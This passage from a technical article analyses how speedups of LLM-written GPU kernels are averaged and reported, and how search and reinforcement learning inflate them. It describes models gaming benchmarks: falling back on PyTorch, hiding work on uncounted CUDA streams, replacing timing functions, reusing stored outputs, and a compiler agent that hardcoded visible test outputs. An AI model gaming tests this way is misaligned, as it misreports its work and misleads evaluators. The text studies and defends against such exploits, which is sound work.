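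Other evaluators seem to count a failure as zero. *AdaExplore* lists GPT-5-mini at 0.34× on Level 2, with 22% of tasks correct and 9% above 1.2×. The fast kernels alone would lift an arithmetic mean over correct kernels above 0.34×, but the figure fits a mean over all tasks with each failure counted as zero. This method penalises failure heavily, and the result no longer describes the speed of any kernel. It works only with an arithmetic mean, since a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

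*D2K-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn expert designs into efficient kernels, reports an average speedup only for models that solved all 26 of its tasks, so every average covers the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged speedups of 2.68× and 3.33× in the benchmark's two configurations, measured against the first correct kernels from another model, Fable 5. However, a single failure excludes a model, and only three models qualified. For the others, the benchmark provides fast_p and a separate performance score, both covering all 26 tasks.

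### The best of many attempts

An evaluator can also raise an average by keeping the fastest of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five. METR kept the best of up to 300 and found the average still rising after 200. METR measured a geometric mean of 1.81× for o3-mini, and 2.01× when it chose the best kernel for each task from all the models, which was higher than any single model's average.

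Taking the best kernel is legitimate because a developer could do the same, but the speedup then depends on the budget as well as the model. METR estimated that optimising a task with o3-mini would pay for itself only if the program ran for about 27 hours on an H100 afterwards.

### Gimlet Labs' "87% faster"

Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* has a headline figure that leaves out a lot. The start-up asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to write kernels in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. It announced that the kernels ran 87% faster than PyTorch across 215 KernelBench tasks.

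The 87% speedup is a geometric mean of 1.87×, which corresponds to a running time about 47% shorter. Gimlet Labs counted failed and slower kernels as 1× and kept the best result from any model for each task. GPT-5 alone averaged about 1.2×, and choosing the best of the eight models raised this to 1.31×. The average reached 1.87× after the company also gave the models CUDA versions of the kernels and performance profiles, and again kept the best result for each task. Part of that last increase may come from the extra attempts rather than the extra information.

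The company was right to exclude four Level 2 tasks that models had reduced to trivial answers, including task 83, where o3 had achieved a speedup of more than 9,000×. If those four had counted as just 1,000× each, the average would have been about 2.1×.

Other outliers remained. The median was 1.35×, and the geometric mean fell to 1.5× without the speedups of 10× or more. The geometric means with and without these speedups imply that they came from between about 10 and 28 of the 215 kernels and provided roughly 40% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gimlet Labs suspected that noise in timing small kernels had inflated these speedups. In *KForge*, a paper from the same company, Sereda, St. John and colleagues (2025) also warn that launch overhead can dominate KernelBench's small tasks, and report fast_p rather than an average speedup.

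In November 2025, Gimlet Labs updated its post with results on KernelBench v0.1, which has larger inputs. The average speedup fell to 1.24× according to the summary, or 1.22× according to the main text. The company attributes the drop to the new benchmark version, not to a different kind of average. It calls the new figures the most accurate and keeps the old ones for the record.

The company attributes one showcased program's 4.65× speedup on a Mamba 2 network mainly to fused kernels. But the published program never runs the Metal code it contains, and sends those operations to ordinary PyTorch functions instead. Any speedup from this version must come from the rewritten PyTorch code or from a measurement error.

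### From faster kernels to a faster model

None of these averages shows how much faster a complete neural network would run. That depends on how much of the running time the improved kernels take up, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If operation $i$ takes a share $p_i$ of the total time and becomes $s_i$ times as fast, then

$$\text{share of time saved} = \sum_i p_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{s_i}\right)$$

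This is the ratio of total times in another form, with shares from a real program in place of the benchmark's. A 1.235× speedup on an operation that takes 3% of the time saves 0.6%. On one that takes 40%, it saves 7.6%. (Agarwal and colleagues give 9% for the second case, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

The law can also show that a result is implausible. Gimlet Labs reports that DeepSeek R1 sped up an attention block by more than 18×. The new program still calls PyTorch's attention operation and replaces only the addition and layer normalisation that follow it. For an 18× speedup, those two steps would have to take at least 94% of the original time. But the attention step compares each of 16,384 positions with every other, so it almost certainly takes most of the time. The 18× is therefore probably a measurement error.

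Agarwal and colleagues measured the shares in seven real workloads on A100 GPUs. They treated matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and convolution as already optimal, and counted operations such as normalisation, softmax and table lookups as addressable, meaning that a generated kernel might improve them. The highest possible speedup in this table assumes that all addressable work takes no time at all:

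| Workload | Addressable share of time | Highest possible speedup | Published estimate of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (distilled from DeepSeek R1), inference | 8.9% | 1.10× | 1.32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, training | 16.1% | 1.19× | 2.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, inference | 16.8% | 1.20× | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 41.9% | 1.72× | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image network, inference | 46.1% | 1.86× | none |
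| ResNet-50 image network, training | 55.3% | 2.24× | none |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 58.2% | 2.39× | 8.63% |

Even perfect kernels for the addressable operations would make the 70-billion-parameter language model only 10% faster. The recommender has more to gain. A single table-lookup operation takes 37.4% of its inference time, so doubling that operation's speed would cut the total by almost 19%. An unweighted average over benchmark tasks would give this operation no more weight than any other.

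The estimates in the last column multiply the addressable share by the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch and by the time its median winning kernel saved. Agarwal and colleagues describe these rates as specific to each field, but the language-model rates match those measured on recommender tasks, where GPT-5.6 did better. Using its KernelBench results instead (22 wins in 56 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235×) lowers the three language-model estimates to between 0.7% and 1.3%, in line with the realistic gain of roughly 1% given in the paper's summary.

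However, the addressable shares may be too low, because three of the 22 verified wins were convolutions, which the researchers had classified as already optimal. The shares could also change under other settings, since each workload ran with only one batch size and one set of input shapes.

### What to publish with an average

Evaluators should publish the baseline time, the kernel time and the correctness result for every task. Readers can then calculate any of these averages, remove a suspicious task, or weight each task by its share of their own workload. This takes almost no extra work, because the harness already records the times.

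Reports should also state which mean the headline figure uses, how many tasks it covers, how it treats failed and slow kernels, and how many attempts the LLM had. The median and fast_1 show whether a few kernels account for the result, and the mean without the largest speedups shows how much those speedups raise the average. A claim about a whole neural network needs a measurement of that network, or at least a profile of where its time goes.

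Gimlet Labs published most of these details further down its post. A fuller headline would have given a median speedup of 1.35× and a geometric mean of 1.87× over eager PyTorch for the best kernels from eight models on 215 tasks, with failures counted as 1× and four degenerate tasks left out.

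## What repeated search and reinforcement learning do to these loopholes

Systems that write fast kernels usually generate many candidates and keep the fastest one that passes. This favours errors, because the system will choose a candidate with a false 100× speedup over any with a real 1.3× speedup. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it trains a model to produce more high-scoring code, and false speedups score highly.

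### A 1% error rate over 300 attempts

Suppose a share $q$ of a model's kernels pass the correctness check with a false speedup. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ kernels is false is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The table below assumes an error rate of 1%, a 1.3× speedup for every genuine kernel, and an apparent 100× speedup for every false one. It also assumes that the harness keeps the fastest kernel for each task.

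| Attempts per task | Chance of at least one false kernel | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.36× |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.61× |
| 300 | 95.1% | 81× |

The model is no better in the last row than in the first. These sample counts are realistic, since Zhang and colleagues took five samples per task and METR made up to 300 attempts.

Real errors cluster on the tasks that have a weakness. If a tenth of the tasks have an error rate of 10% and the others have none, the overall rate is still 1%. But 300 attempts will find a false kernel on practically every weak task and none elsewhere, for a mean of about 2.0×. After a long search, the score depends mainly on how many tasks have a loophole, and much less on how often the model finds it.

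Screening helps less than it might seem. If a reviewer catches 60% of the false kernels in the evenly spread example, the error rate falls to 0.4%, but the chance that at least one gets through in 300 attempts is still 70%.

Shortcuts also appear without this pressure. The two faulty softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found came from ordinary sampling, and GPT-5.5 wrote its ReLU shape guard in a single turn. Repeated search mainly raises the odds that a kernel with a shortcut becomes the final answer.

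### PyTorch fallbacks in Kevin

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B, an open model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. The model wrote a kernel, received compiler errors or a speedup figure, and tried again, for four turns per task. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

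In early experiments, a much smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. A copy runs at 1.0× the reference's speed, so it scores 1.3. Some submissions included a CUDA kernel but fell back on PyTorch if it failed. Others defined a CUDA class and then replaced it with an empty class that inherited everything from the reference.

The training method explains why such a low speedup was attractive. It samples 16 responses to each task and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

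$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the response more likely. If 15 responses fail and one copies the reference, the copy gets $A = \sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. The size of the reward cancels out, so training reinforces the copy as strongly as it would a genuine kernel with a 3× speedup that was the only success among the 16 responses.

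Honest successes weaken this effect. If eight responses fail, seven honest kernels reach a 1.2× speedup and one response copies the reference, the copy gets an advantage of only 0.76, while each honest kernel gets 1.03. This supports one of Baronio and colleagues' remedies, starting from a stronger model.

On Level 2 tasks, QwQ-32B fused simple operations such as ReLU and left the harder convolution to PyTorch. The original KernelBench allows this, but Baronio and colleagues wanted the model to write the whole task in CUDA. They therefore gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's operators or contained the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`. These rules are easy to enforce, but they can reject harmless code and they catch only known tricks.

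The harness also let a new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output, so Baronio and colleagues changed it to run the new kernel first.

The trained model reached a mean speedup of 1.10× over eager mode on 100 tasks it had not trained on, up from 0.53× for QwQ-32B. Both figures take the best of 16 attempts, each with eight turns, and count failed tasks as zero.

Fallbacks remain a problem in newer training runs. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a form of reward hacking, and its verifier detects and penalises them.

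### CUDA-L1's fall from 17.7× to 3.12×

CUDA-L1 shows how much a timing loophole can inflate a published result. Li and colleagues first reported an average speedup of 17.7× across all 250 KernelBench tasks, with a maximum of 449×. They then found that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) ran work on extra streams that the timer didn't count. They now report an average of 3.12×, a median of 1.42× and a maximum of 120×.

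If the other 168 programs averaged 3.12× in the first version, the 82 programs must have averaged about 48×. The revised mean still includes the 120× result from the degenerate task 83. Without it, the mean would be about 2.65×.

CUDA-L1's training method uses speedup as the reward and also puts the fastest programs, with their scores, into later prompts as examples for the model to learn from. A false speedup can therefore spread through both the reward and the examples.

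The model also found other ways to raise its score. Some programs reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task. Others reused answers stored under an input's memory address, and in a few cases the outdated answer was within the tolerance. GitHub users found that a program could delay the computation until the correctness check.

Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for the extra streams, and the harness now rejects outputs that aren't ordinary PyTorch arrays. They had concluded that prompt instructions alone couldn't solve the stream problem. They also added four defences to the training process:

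- When the reward jumps, a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, reviews the code. Li and colleagues report a detection accuracy of over 60%.
- The reviewer sees the three most similar cases from a database of more than 500 known hacks, which the developers credit with improving detection accuracy by 25%.
- The training process limits how far a reward can stand out from the others.
- If a program is more than 3× as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, the harness times it again on another GPU of the same type. The two measurements must agree to within 10%.

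Li and colleagues limit rewards by subtracting the mean reward, dividing by the standard deviation and capping the result at 1.5. If speedups average 1.3× with a standard deviation of 0.2, every speedup above 1.6× earns the same reward. They justify the value of 1.5 by saying that a 1.5× speedup is already significant, but in the formula 1.5 is the number of standard deviations above the mean.

This limit stops a false 100× speedup from dominating an update, but the speedup still earns the highest possible reward. Timing a program on a second GPU removes random errors, but a program that hides work on another stream will look just as fast there. The changes to the timer and the output check matter most because they stop false results from earning any reward.

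### Stepped rewards in CUDA Agent

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, avoided speedup as a reward altogether. Their model, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gets one of four values for each kernel:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct, but not clearly faster than eager mode | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than eager mode | 2 |
| More than 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile | 3 |

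A kernel with a false 100× speedup therefore earns no more reward than a legitimate kernel that narrowly beats both baselines. Dai and colleagues got a geometric mean speedup of 2.11× over torch.compile when they trained with these rewards, compared with 1.25× when they used the raw speedup as the reward. The share of tasks with a kernel faster than torch.compile rose from 60.4% to 96.8%.

This is good evidence that raw speedup is a poor training signal. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking, because the paper reports no hacking rate. Dai and colleagues emphasise that raw speedups contain outliers and favour easy tasks.

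Stepped rewards don't discourage falling back on PyTorch's ready-made functions, since a copy of the reference still earns 1 and a failed kernel earns −1. The environment therefore blocks calls to those functions. It also protects the test scripts from changes, and the training set excludes tasks whose outputs are constant or nearly constant.

Dai and colleagues call the environment "non-hackable", which is too strong. It still tests each kernel on five random inputs from the task's own generator, so a kernel that works only for positive numbers could earn the full reward if the generator never produces negative ones. For the published scores, they also chose the kernel with the highest speedup from each run of up to 200 turns, which makes any remaining false speedup more likely to be selected.

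The test tasks include the three degenerate ones from Level 2, but these can't explain the main result. Even if each had counted as a 100× speedup, removing them would only lower the Level 2 mean over torch.compile from 2.80× to about 2.5×.

### Public gains that disappear in private tests

An evaluator can measure the effect of search by keeping a second score hidden from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues did this for 43 GPU tasks from KernelBench and ten algorithmic tasks, such as scheduling and packing, in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026).

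On the GPU tasks, the public score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a complete neural network that used the kernel. On the algorithmic tasks, the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full set. Each agent made 100 changes to its code, guided only by the public score.

Zhao and colleagues counted a GPU task as reward hacking if the public speedup was above 1.0× and the private speedup was 1.0× or less, or if the private test failed. The hacking rate is the share of tasks that meet this definition. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each expressed as a fraction of the baseline's performance.

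| Model | GPU tasks: rate | GPU tasks: gap | Algorithmic tasks: rate | Algorithmic tasks: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |

The models' ranking by hacking rate reverses between the two kinds of task, so the rate doesn't seem to be a stable trait of a model. Results on the ten algorithmic tasks also varied widely between runs.

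"Hacking" is a misleading name for what these rates measure, because timing noise can make a kernel count as a hack even if it exploits no loophole. By Amdahl's law, a genuine 1.3× speedup on an operation that takes 3% of the time makes the whole network only 0.7% faster. A random timing error with a standard deviation of 1% would hide that gain about a quarter of the time. Even a kernel exactly as fast as the baseline could count as a hack. At least one of 100 noisy measurements would almost certainly put it above 1.0×, and its private score would then fall at or below 1.0× about half the time.

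The figures are still strong evidence that a public speedup often brings no gain in real use. The difference between public and private success also grew during the search, from 26.4% of GPU tasks after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the genuine improvements and later ones increasingly exploit the public test. But selecting among noisy timings would produce the same trend without any exploitation.

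More optimisation doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own agent code and keeps versions with better scores. The hacking rate on a set of KernelBench tasks fell over successive versions. However, the system chose those versions by their scores on other kinds of task, so it wasn't selecting directly for kernel speed.

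### Asking the agent to criticise its own changes

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent could catch its own shortcuts. From time to time, they showed the model the history of its changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into later prompts. These are the average hacking rates for the three models:

| When the agent reviewed its changes | GPU tasks | Algorithmic tasks |
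|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With a 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With a 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15% chance of review helped when 10% and 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so the improvement may be partly luck. Reviewing each new best score raised the rate on algorithmic tasks by about 21 points, even though that is a more sensible time to check, since a false result would enter the search then. Self-criticism is therefore not a dependable defence, at least while the agent's only score is the public one.

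### Kernels tuned to the measured configurations

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) examined the code behind such failures. The study used kernels written in Apple's Metal language for 10 scientific tasks from the earlier benchmark *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) and 12 new cryptographic tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each revised a working kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher on a few measured configurations (particular task sizes and settings).

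After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out configuration. Of 53 kernels that had gained at least 5% on the measured configurations, 16, or 30%, failed to carry the gain over. Gallego divides the shortcuts into four types, with speedups relative to the starting kernel:

| Type of failure | Cases | Example | Measured | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the measured case, slow code for others | 9 | GPT-5.5, 3D Fourier transform | 2.95× | 0.23× |
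| Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cryptographic lookup check | 36.5× | incorrect |
| Special code for a held-out case that the task description revealed | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| A method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |

The Fourier transform kernel has a fast branch for a size that the benchmark measures. For other sizes, it uses a general method whose work grows with the square of the size, which made it more than four times slower than the kernel GPT-5.5 started from.

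The four kernels that exploited a revealed case passed the held-out test, so they aren't among the 16 failures. The remaining two failures were harmless because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration. Leaving those two out lowers the share of bad results to 26%, and adding the four kernels to all 16 failures raises it to 38%.

Gallego then removed the revealed configurations from the task descriptions and ran new searches. The resulting code no longer had special cases for those configurations. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Hiding a configuration didn't help when a model could guess it from a public standard, such as a common hash length.

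Of the nine kernels with slow general code, six were only 5% to 12% slower than the starting kernel, and one was 1% faster. A user who needs only the measured sizes might reasonably prefer these kernels. But the task descriptions called for code that handles any configuration, and a held-out test that checked only correctness would have missed the slowdowns.

Gallego also calculates how far a repeatedly used test can be trusted. Let $B$ be the range of possible scores, $N$ the number of test configurations and $k$ the number of bits of feedback the search receives. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the true average score is no more than $r$ below the measured one, where

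$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Ten rounds that reveal only "better" or "worse" give $k = 10$. With three configurations and $\beta = 0.05$, $r$ is $1.33B$, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to $0.1B$ would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the search received exact timings instead.

The formula gives the inflation that an evaluator can't rule out, which may be far more than actually occurs. It also assumes that configurations are drawn at random, whereas benchmark designers usually choose them by hand. The proof shows only that a search can inflate its score, although Gallego describes gaming as inevitable. In the experiments, 70% of the gains carried over.

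### Overfitting or deliberate exploitation?

A kernel overfits when the search keeps whatever works on the measured cases and nothing rewards it for working on other cases. Deliberate exploitation requires the model to recognise a weakness in the test and write code that exploits it. Both produce the same gap between public and private scores, so evidence of intent has to come from the code and the model's explanations.

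One of Claude Opus 4.7's kernels in Gallego's study looks like pure overfitting. It made a shared routine 2.10 times as fast in the measured mode, but the held-out mode used so many copies of the routine that it ran only 0.34 times as fast. The code contains no branch for the measured mode, and the held-out mode never appears in the model's reasoning over ten rounds.

In other cases, it is less clear whether the shortcut was meant to deceive. Opus called one fast branch "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified another by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". Both models had identified which cases counted, but they said so openly, and the branches may have been intended as ordinary specialisation. A fallback in *Kevin* printed a message that the custom kernel had failed and PyTorch would run instead, which suggests that the fallback was not meant to deceive.

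Zhao and colleagues found a much clearer exploit in *SpecBench*, which tests agents on larger programs. An agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

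Such deliberate exploits were rare in their manual review. Far more programs had features that worked separately but not together, or that failed on unusual inputs. Gallego likewise did not instruct any model to game the test.

The reward in CUDA-L1 depended on measured speed, so training would have reinforced extra CUDA streams whether the model added them to hide work from the timer or to run it in parallel. The 82 affected programs show that training exploited the timer, but not that the model understood what it was doing.

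## Checking a suspicious result: hardware limits, profilers and code review

A speedup of 100× or more is a good reason to inspect a kernel. An evaluator can compare the kernel's running time with the chip's limits, check that the submitted code produced the output, or have a person or a language model read the source. These checks catch false speedups that correctness tests and timers miss, but they can also reject legitimate code.

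### The shortest time the hardware allows

The hardware floor is the shortest time an operation can take, given the chip's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth. If the operation needs $F$ arithmetic operations and has to move $Q$ bytes to or from main memory, then

$$T_{\text{floor}} = \max\left(\frac{F}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}},\ \frac{Q}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger time rather than the sum because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time.

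In its post on KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16. The multiplication requires 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, which take 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations per second. Reading both matrices and writing the product moves about 100 megabytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The minimum is the longer of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, either the kernel skipped work or the timing left some out.

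Real kernels should take noticeably longer than this floor, because the calculation leaves out launch overhead and assumes that the Tensor Cores are never idle and that each number is read from main memory only once. The lab therefore recommends a closer look even at kernels whose runtime only just reaches the floor.

The same arithmetic rules out the 374× speedup of GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged. The input takes up 6.4 gigabytes, so reading it and writing an output of the same size moves 12.9 gigabytes. An H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the task should take at least about 2.7 milliseconds. At that speed, a 374× speedup would mean PyTorch took about a second. PyTorch took only 6.97 milliseconds on the enlarged ReLU task on an H100, which has slower memory. An evaluator could have rejected the result without reading the code or trying a negative input.

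### What the floor misses and what it wrongly flags

The calculation depends on using the correct peak rate. Zhang and colleagues list the H200's BF16 rate as 3,958 trillion operations per second, about four times the rate in the Stanford example, although the H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic rate. Their number matches NVIDIA's figure for 8-bit arithmetic on matrices in which half the entries are zero. With that rate, the minimum time for the matrix multiplication would drop to 0.035 milliseconds, and a kernel three times faster than the hardware allows would pass the check.

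Even a correct floor leaves a lot of room for false speedups. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's tool for calculating floors, compares them with the running times of eager PyTorch on KernelBench:

| KernelBench level | Eager PyTorch's time as a multiple of the floor (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.3× |
| Level 2 | 21.6× |
| Level 3 | 54.6× |

On a typical Level 3 network, a kernel could show a false 50× speedup without going below the floor. One reason is that these floors assume perfect fusion, with every intermediate result staying on the chip, and a whole network usually has too many intermediate results for that. The check also can't catch small false gains, such as the 1.741× speedup from a softmax kernel that normalised each chunk of a row separately.

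The floor also holds only if the reference's work is necessary, so a time below it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. If one of the two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the Stanford example were diagonal, a correct kernel could simply scale each row of the other matrix. That would mean moving about 67 megabytes, which takes at least 0.02 milliseconds, or about a seventh of the floor for the full multiplication. A kernel that returns zeros for a task whose correct output is always zero would also go below a floor calculated from the reference's operations.

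An unusually large lead over other competitors can also be a warning. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, by an AI agent called Twinkle, describes a case from GPU MODE, a community that runs kernel-writing competitions. A program for finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices took first place in 1.20 milliseconds on a B200, while the runner-up took 7.10 milliseconds. Twinkle's user asked how that was possible. The program, whose filename included the word "reuse", turned out to be reusing stored results. It has since come off the leaderboard.

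### Scoring kernels against the floor

Some benchmarks use the floor in the score itself. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* has 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. SOLAR traces each PyTorch reference, rewrites its operations in a standard mathematical notation, and counts the arithmetic and memory traffic. When it meets an unfamiliar operation, a language model writes the conversion, and the tool checks the result against PyTorch. If $T_b$ is the time of a baseline program, a kernel that takes $T_k$ scores

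$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{floor}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{floor}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{floor}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the floor scores 1. With a floor of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A time below the floor triggers a review of both the kernel and the floor.

NVIDIA's researchers argue that a kernel's speedup over PyTorch is a poor guide to how much faster it could still become. In their tests, speedup and remaining room for improvement were almost uncorrelated (0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. This is a good reason to publish that minimum next to the speedup.

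Their evidence for the score itself is weaker. They report a correlation of 0.98 between the score and the fraction $h$ by which a kernel closes the gap between PyTorch and the floor. But when PyTorch is the baseline, as it apparently was in that test, the formula reduces to $S = 1/(2 - h)$, so the two quantities would be closely related for any set of kernels.

*SOL-ExecBench* is meant to replace a changing software baseline with a fixed target, but its score still depends on the baseline's runtime, $T_b$. NVIDIA doesn't publish its baseline programs and may replace them with faster ones. If the baseline in the example sped up from 100 to 75 microseconds, the kernel's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 without any change to its code.

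Huawei's *CANN Bench* uses the same formula for its Ascend chips, with a floor set by the busiest of six units on the chip. It flags scores above 1 for review instead of capping them. The formula isn't always well defined below the floor, although *CANN Bench* states that it is. With a floor of 60 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a reported time of 20 makes the denominator zero, and a shorter one gives a negative score. The review therefore has to come before any averaging.

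### Cheating on floor-based benchmarks

A floor-based score doesn't stop models from taking shortcuts. NVIDIA ran its own kernel-writing agents on *SOL-ExecBench*, and its automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
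| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Lower precision is sometimes legitimate, and the paper gives no false alarm rate, so some of the 259 may have been acceptable.

One rejected submission used a method that could easily have been an accident. A CUDA graph records a series of kernel launches so that a program can replay them with less overhead, but this submission ran its main kernel on a stream that the recording didn't include. The first run computed the right answer and passed the correctness check, but the timed replays did no work. A floor check would probably have caught this, since an empty replay takes almost no time.

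The harness compares the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run to catch tampering with the timer. It also counts running threads and bans extra streams. The ban rejects legitimate kernels that run independent steps in parallel, but NVIDIA accepts this because kernels for large language models usually gain little from several streams. The researchers also acknowledge that using PyTorch's memory allocator can disadvantage kernels written outside PyTorch on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

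*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) is an independent benchmark of seven problems for a single NVIDIA workstation GPU. It scores each kernel by the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth that the kernel achieves, taking the geometric mean over several input shapes. According to Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, Arledge built the project alone and runs it outside working hours.

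Arledge reports that two of the seven problems reward shortcuts. One asks for softmax with Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects the rounding error in a running total. Kernels that leave out the correction run about twice as fast and still pass the test, because the error shows up only for extreme inputs that the test doesn't include. The other problem asks for matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format. Agents can do the multiplication in BF16 instead and reach 80–90% of peak, presumably the BF16 peak, since Tensor Cores normally run 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit rate. A language model reviews the submissions but misses some of these shortcuts.

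Dividing throughput by the hardware's peak isn't enough to check a result, as the softmax problem shows. If the harness counts the same amount of work for every kernel, a kernel that skips some of it appears to use the chip more efficiently.

### Checking that the submitted kernel did the work

A kernel that calls PyTorch to do the computation usually returns the right answer and takes well over the minimum time the hardware allows. To catch it, the evaluator has to find out which code produced the output.

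Static rules, which examine source code without running it, require the fewest resources. *KernelGenBench*, which tests kernels written in Triton, parses each submission and rejects direct calls to PyTorch's built-in operations, imports of the serving library vLLM, and uses of `ctypes`, a Python module that can load compiled libraries. Static rules are fast and give the same result every time, but submissions can evade them. NVIDIA's researchers found some that stored compiled machine code as encoded text and loaded it at run time, which leaves almost nothing for a rule to inspect.

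Rules can also be too strict. A program that leaves a matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and fuses the remaining steps may be the best solution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* avoids this problem by comparing the names of the kernels that ran with patterns from PyTorch, cuBLAS and cuDNN. It flags a submission only if every kernel belongs to a library. But a program could pass this test by adding one trivial kernel of its own.

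*CANN Bench* uses Huawei's profiler, which records how long each kernel runs on the chip. A submission earns performance credit only if the harness can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel. This catches submissions that move the work to the CPU or to a ready-made kernel. A submission that lost only its performance credit would still score 50 of 100 points for compiling and giving correct answers, so other rules have to reject these submissions. *CANN Bench* also restricts multi-stream programs, including legitimate ones, because the profiler can't reliably track every stream. Human reviewers check precompiled code. The paper doesn't report how many shortcuts these defences have caught.

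Profiling shows that a kernel ran, but not that it affected the program's output. *KernelGenBench* tests for that effect with a replay. The harness runs the submission, saves the output, replaces the Triton kernel with a function that does nothing, and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it, and the harness flags the submission.

The replay catches a decorative kernel whose result the program discards. It can miss a kernel that only copies an answer PyTorch has computed, because disabling the copy changes the output. It can also miss a program that switches to PyTorch when its own kernel crashes. The replacement function doesn't crash, so the program never switches, and the replay returns a different output. The profiler would reveal this case, because the Triton kernel never finished in the original run. But *KernelGenBench* uses profiling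 only on NVIDIA chips and relies on the static scan and the replay for its other five platforms.

The replay could also reject legitimate code, because a disabled kernel appears to return the right result if the second run's output array reuses the memory that held the first run's answer. The harness can avoid this by keeping the first output allocated or by filling free memory with NaNs before the replay.

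*KernelGenBench*'s three checks stopped 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. The shortcuts included direct calls to the target operation and programs that mixed Triton with PyTorch fallbacks.

### Two model reviewers and 453 fast kernels

None of these checks can establish whether a kernel that performed the computation used a valid method. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge this for 453 kernels that had passed the hidden test and beaten the TF32 baseline. For each kernel, each model read the reference, the submitted code and the measured speedup, then labelled the kernel legitimate, one of three kinds of hack, or uncertain.

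| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged the kernel | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
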